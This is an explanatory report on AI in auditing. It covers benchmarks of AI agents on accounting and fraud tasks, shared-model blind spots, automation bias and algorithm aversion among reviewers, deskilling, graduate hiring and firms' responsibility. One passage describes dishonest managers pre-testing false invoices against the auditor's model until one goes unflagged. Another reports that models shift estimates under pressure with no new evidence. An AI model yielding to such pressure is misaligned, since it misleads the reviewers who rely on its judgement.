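Agents do much worse when nobody tells them the method. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks, such as matching two sets of records and explaining the differences. The documents contained deliberate traps, and the instructions left out any method that a competent accountant would know. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56% of the criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts.

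GPT-5.6 Sol met 89% of the checks on the audit workpapers and about 52% of the criteria on the accounting tasks. The two tests differ in several ways, including the software around the model, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the reasoning was already built into the audit templates. Benchek and colleagues examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models and attributed between 59% and 79% of the failures to faulty reasoning.

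*MBABench-2.0* (October 2026) reports similar findings for a related skill, building financial models in spreadsheets. Among agents built on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the attempts with wrong calculations went wrong because the agent misread something or lacked professional judgement, and 13% because it built or delivered the spreadsheet badly. For weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer construction errors but no fewer errors of judgement. If audit agents improve in the same way, their remaining mistakes will be in workpapers that look complete and add up, where reviewers will find them hardest to spot.

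Fraud is the most worrying case. In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) asked models whether passages in which management discussed the company's results were misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, and they came from filings by companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission later took action against over their accounting. The best model, a fairly small one from the Qwen family, identified 24.5% of them, and GPT-5.5 identified 4.1%.

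In this test, the models saw only a passage that management had written to reassure readers, and a person given the same passage might do little better. In another task, Liu and colleagues also supplied the original and corrected figures, and the models rejected management's explanation in nearly all of 34 cases. None of the explanations was honest, so the task doesn't show how often the models would accuse an honest company. GPT-5.5 also sorted descriptions of misconduct into five types of fraud and got 52% right, compared with the 37% it would have scored by always choosing the most common type.

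Panda's test also included GPT-5.5, which reported errors in every clean set of accounts, although it had accepted almost everything in the other experiment. Neither result shows how the model behaves in general. How readily a model raises a doubt seems to depend heavily on the wording of the question and the evidence supplied with it. An audit firm that measures a tool's error rate with one prompt therefore can't assume that the rate will hold with another.

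Older results are now mainly of historical interest. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could identify errors in accounts when given the transaction data, but explained them poorly and struggled to cite the relevant standards. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, on errors in the machine-readable tags that American companies attach to their accounts. Every model scored under 14% on the calculation task, partly because some failed to put their answers in the required format. These tasks differ too much from the 2026 ones to measure progress exactly.

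### When everyone relies on the same model

A second check is useful to the extent that it fails in different places from the first. When Huang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 eight times on each workpaper, it passed 69% of the time. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every workpaper, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of them (0.69^8), but it did so on 44%. It must therefore have got many workpapers right every time and failed repeatedly on others. Running the model again will fix an occasional slip, but it helps much less with workpapers the model repeatedly gets wrong.

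This becomes a problem for the audit if the company uses the same model as its auditor. Suppose a company's ledger contains 100 misstatements, and its finance department uses an AI tool that catches 90% of them. The department corrects those 90, leaving ten. If the auditor's tool also catches 90% but has different weaknesses, it will find about nine of the ten. If it is the same tool with the same instructions, it may find almost none, because it already missed those ten when the company ran it.

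The auditor's firm might have tested its tool properly and measured a miss rate of 10% for misstatements in general. But if the client's tool uses the same model, detection risk for this client could be several times higher. In practice the two tools would use different prompts and data, so they would not miss all the same errors. To measure the overlap, the firm would have to test its tool on errors that the client's tool had missed.

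If a dishonest company's managers can use the same AI model as the auditor, they can test several versions of a false invoice or misleading explanation before the audit starts and keep one that the model doesn't flag. When auditors relied only on their own judgement, managers could guess what they would look for but couldn't test a deception on them in advance.

When several audit firms depend on one model, they may all make the same mistake. Human auditors make different mistakes at different companies, but a model that misreads a certain kind of refund clause may misread it at every company that uses the clause, whoever the auditor is. Every company in an industry could then receive a clean opinion in the same year, including those with unsound accounts. Changing auditors usually brings an independent review, but it would help less than it does now if the new firm used the same model.

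There is little direct evidence yet of how much different models' errors overlap in auditing. Seven of the models that Panda tested, from four developers, gave identical verdicts on all 105 sets of accounts because each model flagged every set. This shows that the models shared false alarms under one flawed prompt, but not whether they would miss the same problems. The FRC expects different models to have somewhat different biases, so it suggests that one can usefully review another's work. An advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can reach every firm once somebody finds a fault. Until then, two firms using that model won't discover the fault by comparing their results, because the results will agree.

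## Why might a human reviewer miss the machine's mistake?

Audit firms rely on people to catch their tools' mistakes, but a reviewer who trusts a tool too much may let its wrong conclusions stand. Psychologists call this automation bias. Reviewers can also trust a tool too little, which is called algorithm aversion, and reject correct conclusions. If the tool has found a misstatement, rejecting its finding can leave the misstatement in the accounts.

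### Two forms of automation bias

The profession's ethics code treats automation bias as a threat to an accountant's objectivity, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*. This bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the auditor acts on wrong advice. Suppose a tool reports that Encore's customer will pay its $400,000 debt because it has made a part payment. The auditor has read the customer's email about faulty goods, but she accepts the tool's conclusion anyway. In an error of omission, she fails to notice something because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose instead that the tool lists the customers in dispute with Encore but leaves this one out, so she never opens its emails.

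An experiment in radiology measured how readily experts act on wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

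Part of that gap may exist because good suggestions helped the radiologists, not only because bad ones misled them. But wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations significantly lowered accuracy compared with working without them.

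The standard reference on errors of omission is a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The newsletter Less Clicks reports that participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the critical events that the aid failed to flag, while those without one missed 3%. Participants with the aid had apparently learned to wait for its alerts.

Omissions are probably a greater danger in auditing than false statements, because they are harder to catch. *Testing Gen AI platforms* describes how Pierpoint, a technical manager at ICAEW, tried several chatbots on audit tasks in 2025 and got a plausible answer about materiality that overlooked warning signs about the company. A reviewer who checked only the reasoning in an answer like that could easily find nothing wrong with it.

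### Fluent text and a good record

A trainee who hasn't understood Encore's correspondence will probably write a muddled note, and her manager can tell from it that something is wrong. A language model's note will be clear whether or not it is correct. The FRC therefore advises firms to warn staff if a tool is known to sound confident when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

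People defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and an explanation attached to a wrong recommendation sometimes makes them trust it more. How a firm describes its tool also affects how much auditors trust it. Ulla and Commerford asked experienced auditors to assess a patent's valuation with the help of an algorithm, described to some as static and to others as learning from new information. The more uncertain the valuation was, the more the auditors favoured the learning algorithm over the static one, according to Gies Business's *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025). A learning algorithm may well be better at uncertain estimates, but it is also harder to inspect, and auditors are least likely to notice its mistakes when the estimate is uncertain.

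An AI tool's good track record gives a reviewer a sensible reason to check its work less. Her trust becomes a bias when she extends it to cases the record doesn't cover, such as when the client is unusual or the developer has just changed the tool's underlying model.

An AI's good record also makes careful checking more expensive. In an invented example, an auditor would want $100 for the effort of reviewing a workpaper properly, and her firm can see whether she reports an error but not whether she really looked. If one workpaper in five contains an error, a bonus of $500 for each error found makes looking worthwhile. If one in 200 does, the bonus has to be $20,000. Bastani and Cachon, two researchers at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant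 rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, so an organisation may rationally decide to adopt AI more slowly, accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff attentive.

Audit firms seldom pay reviewers for each error they find, but reviewers' attention also tends to fall as errors become rarer. In the workpaper test described earlier, the best model failed on about three workpapers in ten, so a reviewer who looks will keep finding mistakes. She will find it much harder to stay alert if the model fails on only one in 200.

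### When auditors discount sound advice

People often give less weight to advice when they think it comes from a computer. In one experiment, people adjusted their own predictions less in response to the same stock forecast when they believed a model had produced it. In another, people preferred their own predictions even after seeing that an algorithm's were more accurate.

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors do this too. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the design in detail. The participants were 170 Big Four audit seniors, averaging about four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge of auditing a fictional bank, whose managers had set aside an allowance for bad loans. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too small and that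 the bank had overstated its earnings by up to $28 million. The firm and the managers disagreed mainly about the value of the property securing the loans. The firm had used three price indices, and the managers had used only the two that gave the highest values.

Half the auditors read that their firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and the other half read that it came from the firm's AI system. The figures and the description of their reliability were identical. The researchers also varied whether management had updated the property values by applying market data uniformly or by relying on the judgement of loan officers and analysts. They then asked each auditor how large an adjustment to propose.

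| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Management applied market data | Management relied on staff judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8m | $22.1m |
| AI system | $11.2m | $19.9m |

When management's method looked objective, auditors proposed an adjustment 43% smaller if the contrary evidence came from AI. When management had relied on judgement, the source made no statistically significant difference. The auditors did not seem to consider AI an improper source, since both groups agreed about equally strongly that their firm considered its source credible. They thought better of management's evidence when it came from a uniform method, regardless of who had produced the contrary evidence. But this better opinion noticeably reduced their adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from AI.

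The result is less solid than the table suggests. The researchers dropped 29 of 199 participants who couldn't correctly recall either the source of the evidence or management's method. The evidence that aversion depends on management's method is an interaction effect, which was no longer statistically significant when everyone was included (one-tailed p = 0.16, up from 0.02). The 43% gap in the left-hand column is much clearer among the remaining 170. Only 4% of those 170 had ever worked with AI on an audit, and the experiment predates the spread of language models.

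A newer study, *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), suggests why experienced auditors might react this way. The researchers gave highly experienced auditors a case in which management proposed an aggressive discount rate, the figure that converts future cash into today's value. A valuation specialist pointed this out in every version, and the versions differed only in the specialist's reliance on AI. Before the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill, which was often a digital one, and others wrote about their strongest.

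The auditors who had just thought about their weakest skill discounted the advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they judged the specialist to be less competent. Those who had thought about their strongest skill did not. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes a second experiment that added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. The auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that apparent distrust of the machine is partly self-protection by people who feel their expertise is losing value. Because the advice was a warning about the client's figure, the auditors who dismissed it became less sceptical of the client.

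Auditors' aversion to AI may fade as they get used to it. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives chose a value for a patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. Executives whose companies used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI. This is the opposite of aversion, although the executives were clients, not auditors.

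The research notes *Automation bias rates in military AI decision-making scenarios* (2026) describe a much larger study, of 9,000 people judging military scenarios. People with very little experience of AI were averse to it. Those with moderate experience showed the most automation bias, switching their answers to match the AI 25% to 29% of the time, and those with long experience struck a better balance. If auditors follow the same pattern, the seniors that Commerford and colleagues tested were at the first stage, averse to AI, and many of their successors, who now have agents in their everyday software, are reaching the stage at which people trust it too much.

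### Experts reviewing wrong answers

Commerford and colleagues and Peecher and colleagues both gave their auditors sound advice. An auditor who followed it without thinking would have looked like a good auditor, so these experiments could detect aversion but not automation bias. The best recent test of what reviewers do with a wrong answer used teachers.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 for others, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had.

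When a mark was too harsh and labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' corrected marks were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, the distance was 22% greater after adjusting for differences between the groups (14% before). When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Most of the error therefore came from seeing a mark first, which pulled the teachers towards it whoever had given it, and the algorithm label added a little more. The teachers who deferred most to the algorithm were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, which would also describe many of the junior auditors who first look at a tool's output.

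A misstatement that a tool passes as correct resembles the generous mark. If auditors behaved like the teachers, they would catch this kind of mistake by a tool about as often as they catch a colleague's. That is mildly encouraging, but auditors have no answer key to check against.

The teachers also rated the algorithm well below a human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, even in the harsh case, where they deferred to it more. This is a reason for caution about surveys of auditors' attitudes. ICAS (2026) found that 72% of accounting professionals fear that generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions, but people with that fear can still accept an output without checking it properly.

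### What people and machines achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better at creating content and at tasks where people already outperformed the AI.

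Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, but only 171 comparisons had tested the AI by itself.

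*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 medical trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Either the physicians with access overruled good answers or they didn't know how to get them from the model.

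A reviewer can make a good tool's results worse by overturning more right conclusions than she corrects wrong ones. Suppose a tool reaches 100 conclusions and ten are wrong. The reviewer corrects four of the ten but also overturns five of the 90 that were right. Eleven conclusions are now wrong, one more than if she had not reviewed them. If the tool had been wrong only twice and she had corrected and overturned conclusions at the same rates, her review would have left about seven wrong conclusions instead of two.

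This doesn't mean that audit firms should remove the reviewer, because the count gives every mistake equal weight. If she wrongly doubts a good debt, the team does some unnecessary testing, but if she wrongly accepts a bad one, the accounts may be materially misstated. Catching one misstatement justifies many unnecessary queries, until they take up time she needs for other work. The averages also cover very different tasks, so they are a poor guide to any particular one. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the 2026 data when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

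Early experiments on auditors who use generative AI look more positive. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports that in one experiment on fraud risk, novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best. This fits the general pattern, since listing possible frauds is closer to creating content than to making a decision, and a poor suggestion on the list does little harm. The seminar abstract *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* describes another experiment, in which auditors were more likely to speak up about a problem in the audit when they used a chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. But neither experiment tested whether auditors notice a mistake that the AI presents confidently. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment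 Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand work to generative AI will feel less motivated and will then judge a later task less well. They have proposed two experiments to test this.

An auditor who suspects a mistake may ask the tool to reconsider, but its second answer is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine language models estimate balances such as a bad-debt allowance, then sent them messages that disputed their estimates but offered no new evidence. When the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure, no model moved significantly towards it, which is better than human auditors did in some experiments. But some models moved towards a more cautious figure when the message came from the engagement partner or a colleague. A partner who challenges an estimate and sees it move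 in her direction may take this as confirmation, when the estimate may have changed only because she objected.

### Warnings, accountability and forming a view first

Firms usually address this with training, and there is some evidence that even a short warning helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a set of experiments from 2026, had people classify samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. In one experiment, 93% of participants warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. The participants who followed the bad advice most also tended to find the AI most helpful, so an audit firm that judges a tool by how much its staff like it could be misled.

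Accountability also seems to help. Less Clicks reports that a 2000 follow-up by the team behind the 1999 experiment found lower rates of automation bias among people who were accountable for their decisions. Auditors already have plenty of accountability, since partners review their work and inspectors may read the file years later. Its effect on their behaviour probably depends on what they think they will have to defend. An auditor has more motive to look at the evidence if she expects questions about her reasoning than if she expects only a check that someone signed the review box.

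A more demanding remedy is to have the auditor form her own view before she sees the machine's. The audit risk formula shows why this could matter. If a tool misses 10% of misstatements and an auditor working independently misses 30%, together they miss 3%. But if she sees the tool's clean result first and then overlooks 80% of what it missed, together they miss 8%. Medicine offers some support for keeping the judgements separate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that pooling the answers of people and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because they made different mistakes.

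Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before looking at the AI's answer and its sources, then verify them and write down a conclusion. They have not tested whether this improves judgement. They warn that the extra steps take time and may become a formality, and that an accountant who has committed to a number may cling to it even when the AI has a better one.

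That last problem affects the other remedies too. A warning that makes auditors doubt bad advice may also make them doubt good advice. The exercise that Peecher and colleagues used to overcome aversion might also make auditors more willing to accept a wrong answer. Their experiments could not show this because the advice was always sound. A firm that wants to know whether its training works would have to measure both how often auditors accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

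### What a budget and a deadline change

In the experiment by Commerford and colleagues, an auditor could write down an adjustment of $5 million or $25 million with the same effort. On a real engagement, some choices are harder than others. If a tool reports that Encore's debts are sound, the auditor can accept that in a minute, while doubting it means hours of reading that the fee may not cover. If the tool reports that the allowance is $2 million too low, accepting that means an argument with management shortly before the deadline, so doubting the tool is easier.

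Time pressure should push auditors towards automation bias when the machine finds nothing, and towards aversion when it finds a problem. Both would lead them to accept the client's figure. This is an inference, but it fits research on pressure in auditing. Wang's review reports that client pressure reduced the adjustments auditors proposed, although very intense pressure could backfire and make them more sceptical. Haste may also make auditors react more strongly to whether a source is labelled as human or machine. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that this reaction is most likely when auditors are not thinking hard about the evidence itself.

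Direct evidence from real workplaces is thin. In a medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient were indistinguishable from the notes of those who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look the same if busy physicians had ignored the chatbot. The evidence on auditing comes mainly from interviews. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that firms were prepared to deal with automation bias and complacency through controlled deployment and training, but this is evidence about the firms' plans more than about how their reviewers behave.

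Among auditors, the experiments support aversion more strongly than automation bias. The support is strongest when the AI's evidence contradicts management, management's own method looks objective, and the auditor has little experience of AI or feels threatened by it. But researchers have mostly looked for aversion, and there is good evidence of automation bias in other professions. Automation bias seems more likely when an auditor has used a tool for a year without trouble, the tool reports nothing unusual, and the budgeted hours have run out. These conditions will probably become more common as the tools improve, and neither Commerford and colleagues nor Peecher and colleagues tested auditors under them.

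## What happens to auditors' skill when AI does the routine work?

Junior auditors learn judgement partly by doing routine work. A trainee who matches Encore's overdue invoices to later bank receipts will sooner or later find a payment that bounced a week afterwards, or one that settled a different invoice. Years later, as a manager, she knows to look for both. Most people who review an AI tool's audit work today trained before the tool existed. The worry is that AI will take over the routine work and end this kind of learning, so that juniors are later promoted to review AI on tasks they have never done.

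If auditors do lose skill when AI takes over routine work, the harm will appear late. Suppose a firm hands all its reconciliations to AI in 2026, and the people who review them have between six and 12 years' experience. The first reviewers who have never done reconciliations by hand will appear in 2032, and after 2038 no reviewer will have done them. So the firm could see no decline for years even if the loss of practice does erode skill.

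The FRC names the erosion of human knowledge and expertise as an organisational risk in its 2026 guidance, but the guidance covers only risks to the quality of audits that use the AI. That scope is reasonable in a document for people who build tools, but eroded skill eventually becomes a risk to audit quality too, because the FRC's safeguards rely on competent reviewers.

The first step of the argument is open to question, because some routine work probably teaches very little. Posting confirmation letters, for example, doesn't teach much scepticism. But other work only looks simple. In *Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution*, Samiolo, Spence and Toh drew on 44 interviews with auditors, regulators and AI software providers to question the usual account of how technology will affect apparently low-level audit tasks. The last step is also uncertain, because partners already use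 valuations that they couldn't have produced themselves, though they can ask a specialist who could.

### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998, when "intelligent" audit software mostly meant programs that applied specialists' knowledge. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory and reviews the tests of it.

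According to the theory, novices rely on such a system readily, while experienced people do so mainly when the task is complex, the system is familiar and its reasoning resembles their own. The effect on decisions depends on whether the user's expertise matches the system's. An expert should make better decisions with an expert system, but a novice may make worse ones because she can't tell whether the information she entered or the answer she got is reasonable.

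The theory predicts that, over the long term, experts lose skills they no longer practise and novices never acquire them. It also predicts that the profession's knowledge will stop growing as people stop debating how to do the work better. This last prediction is very hard to test, and Sutton and colleagues do not test it directly.

The most relevant study of auditors is by Dowling and colleagues (2008), who had audit seniors identify risk factors without software. Seniors from firms whose software forced them through fixed steps did significantly worse than those from firms whose software left them more freedom. But the seniors weren't randomly assigned to firms, so the firms may also have differed in whom they hired or how they trained them.

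An experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008) avoids part of this problem by following people as they learned. One group of management accountants studied with a computerised knowledge system and the other with printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects while learning, but several weeks later, with no materials to consult, it remembered less and performed worse. An audit firm that judged its trainees by the work they produced with the software would have wrongly concluded that the group using it had learned more.

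Other studies found that novices suffer more than experts. When Arnold and colleagues (2004) gave insolvency professionals an intelligent system, it made the novices' decisions more biased and the experts' decisions less biased. Seow (2011) found that when software guided novices closely, they missed weaknesses in a company's controls that the software didn't mention. In interviews by Stensjö (2020), junior auditors admitted they didn't really understand the automated tasks they were completing.

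Sutton and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the deskilling prediction, but two of them invented the theory, and most of the studies tested older software. Unlike with the older software, a junior can ask a language model why a step matters and get an answer in plain words. Juniors who ask could learn more from it than from a fixed checklist.

### The accountants who forgot

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees that they call AccComp. One unit kept the books for other companies, which included calculating depreciation, a way of spreading the cost of an asset such as a machine over several years. In AccComp's country, the amount for tax often differs from the amount in the accounts. Somebody has to track the difference, and mistakes that build up over several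 years are hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp brought in software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. It was accurate, and its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The tax office had routinely sent questions but now sent few, and one accountant answered those by pasting in the software's suggested reply. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. AccComp had one accountant attend outside courses and teach the others. Nobody tested what the others knew, and one of them recalled often not paying attention.

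The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but neither they nor their managers noticed the loss of skill, because the reports were correct. The damage took both forms the theory predicts: a veteran lost knowledge she once had, and two colleagues who joined around the time the software arrived never learned the finer points.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a company-wide system that couldn't do this work, not realising how heavily the staff relied on the old one. The accountant who had attended the courses soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between tax and accounting depreciation, because the accountants hadn't known that the old software had been doing this. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to reconstruct the figures.

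The staff then took apart old spreadsheets, studied the law, attended compulsory courses and wrote manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

This case covers one firm, which did bookkeeping, not auditing. The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. It also isn't independent support for the theory of technology dominance, because Sutton and colleagues already cite earlier reports of what appears to be the same case.

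Still, the case is worrying for auditors because the software worked. It was right for seven years, so its users got none of the practice that occasional failures would have given them. AccComp also had a tax office checking its figures, but if an audit team can no longer recognise a bad reconciliation, the client is unlikely to complain about its clean opinion. An audit firm could test for this loss of skill by switching a tool off for a week and having the team do the work by hand.

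### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The Big Four cut their graduate intake in the UK between 2023 and 2024, according to Scottish Financial News' *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes over entry-level tasks*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 1,399 | 942 | −33% |
| Deloitte | 1,700 | 1,400 | −18% |
| EY | 1,800 | 1,600 | −11% |
| PwC | 1,600 | 1,500 | −6% |
| Total | 6,499 | 5,442 | −16% |

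News reports put KPMG's cut at 29%, which doesn't match the numbers in the same reports. PwC then cut its intake of graduates and school leavers from 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025. People Matters reports that PwC confirmed this to Business Insider.

These totals are for whole firms, which also sell tax advice and consulting, so they don't show how many trainee auditors the firms hired. The timing also weakens the case that AI had already replaced juniors, because KPMG and EY announced agents for their audit platforms only after these cuts. AI may still have affected hiring if firms made the cuts because they expected it to do the work. Chris Lawton of the recruitment firm Robert Half told an ICAEW podcast that companies are hiring juniors more slowly while they work out which skills they will need.

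The firms had several reasons besides AI to cut their graduate intake. Accountancy Age's *The Big Four's new favourite grad is AI* (2025) mentions offshoring, a weak consulting market and partners' wish to protect their returns. PwC's UK head, Marco Amitrano, named AI as a factor, but Fortune (2025) reports that he called poor productivity the largest single cause of the lower intake.

Between 2023 and 2025, UK adverts on the job board Indeed fell by 44% for accountancy graduates and by 33% for all graduates. Most of the fall in accountancy was therefore part of a wider slump. The rest could reflect AI, offshoring or the consulting market, and AI may also have contributed to the wider slump, so the comparison can't isolate AI's effect.

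The figures for 2026 are mostly plans and predictions. ICAEW (2026) reported in April that each of the Big Four planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors. EY expected to take 1,600, the same number as in 2024 if EY counts them as it did before. In the US, PwC was planning to cut entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years, according to internal documents described by Fortune. In Australia and New Zealand, the professional body CA ANZ sees no effect of AI on younger accountants, Tse (2026) reports in *AI won't reduce the need for new accounting entrants*. CA ANZ points to more than 4,000 enrolments in its foundations programme, but enrolments don't show how many people found jobs.

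Mid-sized UK firms predict a 40% fall in graduate trainees and a 49% rise in school leavers, according to a report published by ICAEW. The rise may not make up for the fall. For example, a firm with 100 graduates and 20 school leavers would lose 40 graduates and gain about ten school leavers. Government funding may explain part of the shift. Ministers have restricted funding for level 7 (master's-level) apprenticeships, which include accountancy, to people aged 16 to 21, with an exception for care leavers under 25, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). Many graduates are too old to qualify, so school leavers would be cheaper to train even without AI.

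MHA, a mid-sized firm, has reportedly cut its junior intake from 350 to 200 over two years. It announced 130 new graduate trainees in September 2025 (MHA, 2025), but one year's count of graduates is not enough to confirm or refute the cut.

Hiring fewer juniors leaves firms with fewer people to promote, so they may run short of managers in a few years, but it doesn't by itself erode skill. Those managers' ability to review AI depends on what they did as juniors.

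### Learning judgement sooner

Many firms expect AI to improve auditors' skills rather than erode them. If AI does the copying and matching, they argue, juniors can take on judgement work in their first years. Deloitte has rebuilt its graduate audit training in England and Wales around this idea, as ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes.

Since September 2026, Deloitte's new trainees have been taking 12 of the 14 exams for the ACA, ICAEW's chartered accountancy qualification, in their first year, rather than spreading the exams over three years as earlier trainees did. They also do a work placement and practise on simulated audits, where they prepare a cash reconciliation by hand and review one that an AI tool has produced. In the second year they work on real audits from start to finish, and in the third they sit the last two exams.

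Simulations address the loss of skill by having trainees do the routine task before they review a machine's version of it. A simulation can also include a bounced payment on purpose, which a trainee on a real audit might not see for years. But a trainee might do only a handful of reconciliations where her predecessors did hundreds, and she knows that an exercise probably contains a planted problem.

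There is some support for teaching judgement directly. Sutton and colleagues argue that as work becomes more complex, people are less likely to learn its underlying patterns just by doing it, and that training which passes on experts' knowledge helps. AccComp's recovery also suggests that practice and compulsory courses can rebuild a skill, at least among people who already know accounting. But neither shows that juniors who skip most of the routine work learn judgement sooner. The fraud-risk experiment described earlier doesn't show this either, because it measured what novices could do while using the tool.

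Deloitte's first trainees on the new programme only started this autumn, so there are no results yet. The firm says it will monitor them and adapt. It would be useful to compare them with the last group trained the old way. After two years on real audits, each group would review the same AI-prepared workpapers, with errors planted in them, and the comparison would be based on how many errors each group caught.

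ICAEW (2026) reported in June that junior accountants worry less about losing their jobs than some might expect, but that there is concern that they may miss foundational experience.

Firms also need reliable tests of what their staff have learned. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training materials to an AI platform to help answer a test in a course about using AI, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). The partner had to retake the test. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* adds that the partner is a registered company auditor. The firm found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal tests between July 2025 and February 2026.

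The 28 cases can't give a rate of cheating without the number of tests taken, and KPMG had strengthened its monitoring, so it would have caught more people even if behaviour hadn't changed. Auditors there were also cheating before generative AI. Ho reported in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* that the PCAOB fined the firm $450,000 in 2021 because its auditors had cheated on internal tests. AI now lets them pass without finding a colleague who will share the answers. A firm will learn more about whether its juniors can review a reconciliation by watching them do it without AI than from an online test score.

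## Who answers for a conclusion that a machine reached?

An engagement partner answers for a tool's conclusions even if nobody on her team has the skill to check them. Her firm answers for them too, because it approved the tool and told its staff how to use it. The rules put no responsibility on the tool itself.

### The firm and the partner

The firm's duties come from the International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which requires a firm to run a set of policies and checks called a system of quality management. The system must cover technology, and it should give reasonable assurance that staff follow professional standards and that the firm's audit reports are appropriate. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains that the UK version requires a firm to obtain or develop suitable tools, maintain them, and document how it has addressed the risk of falling short. If a tool misreads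 refund clauses at every client, the firm must be able to show why it approved the tool.

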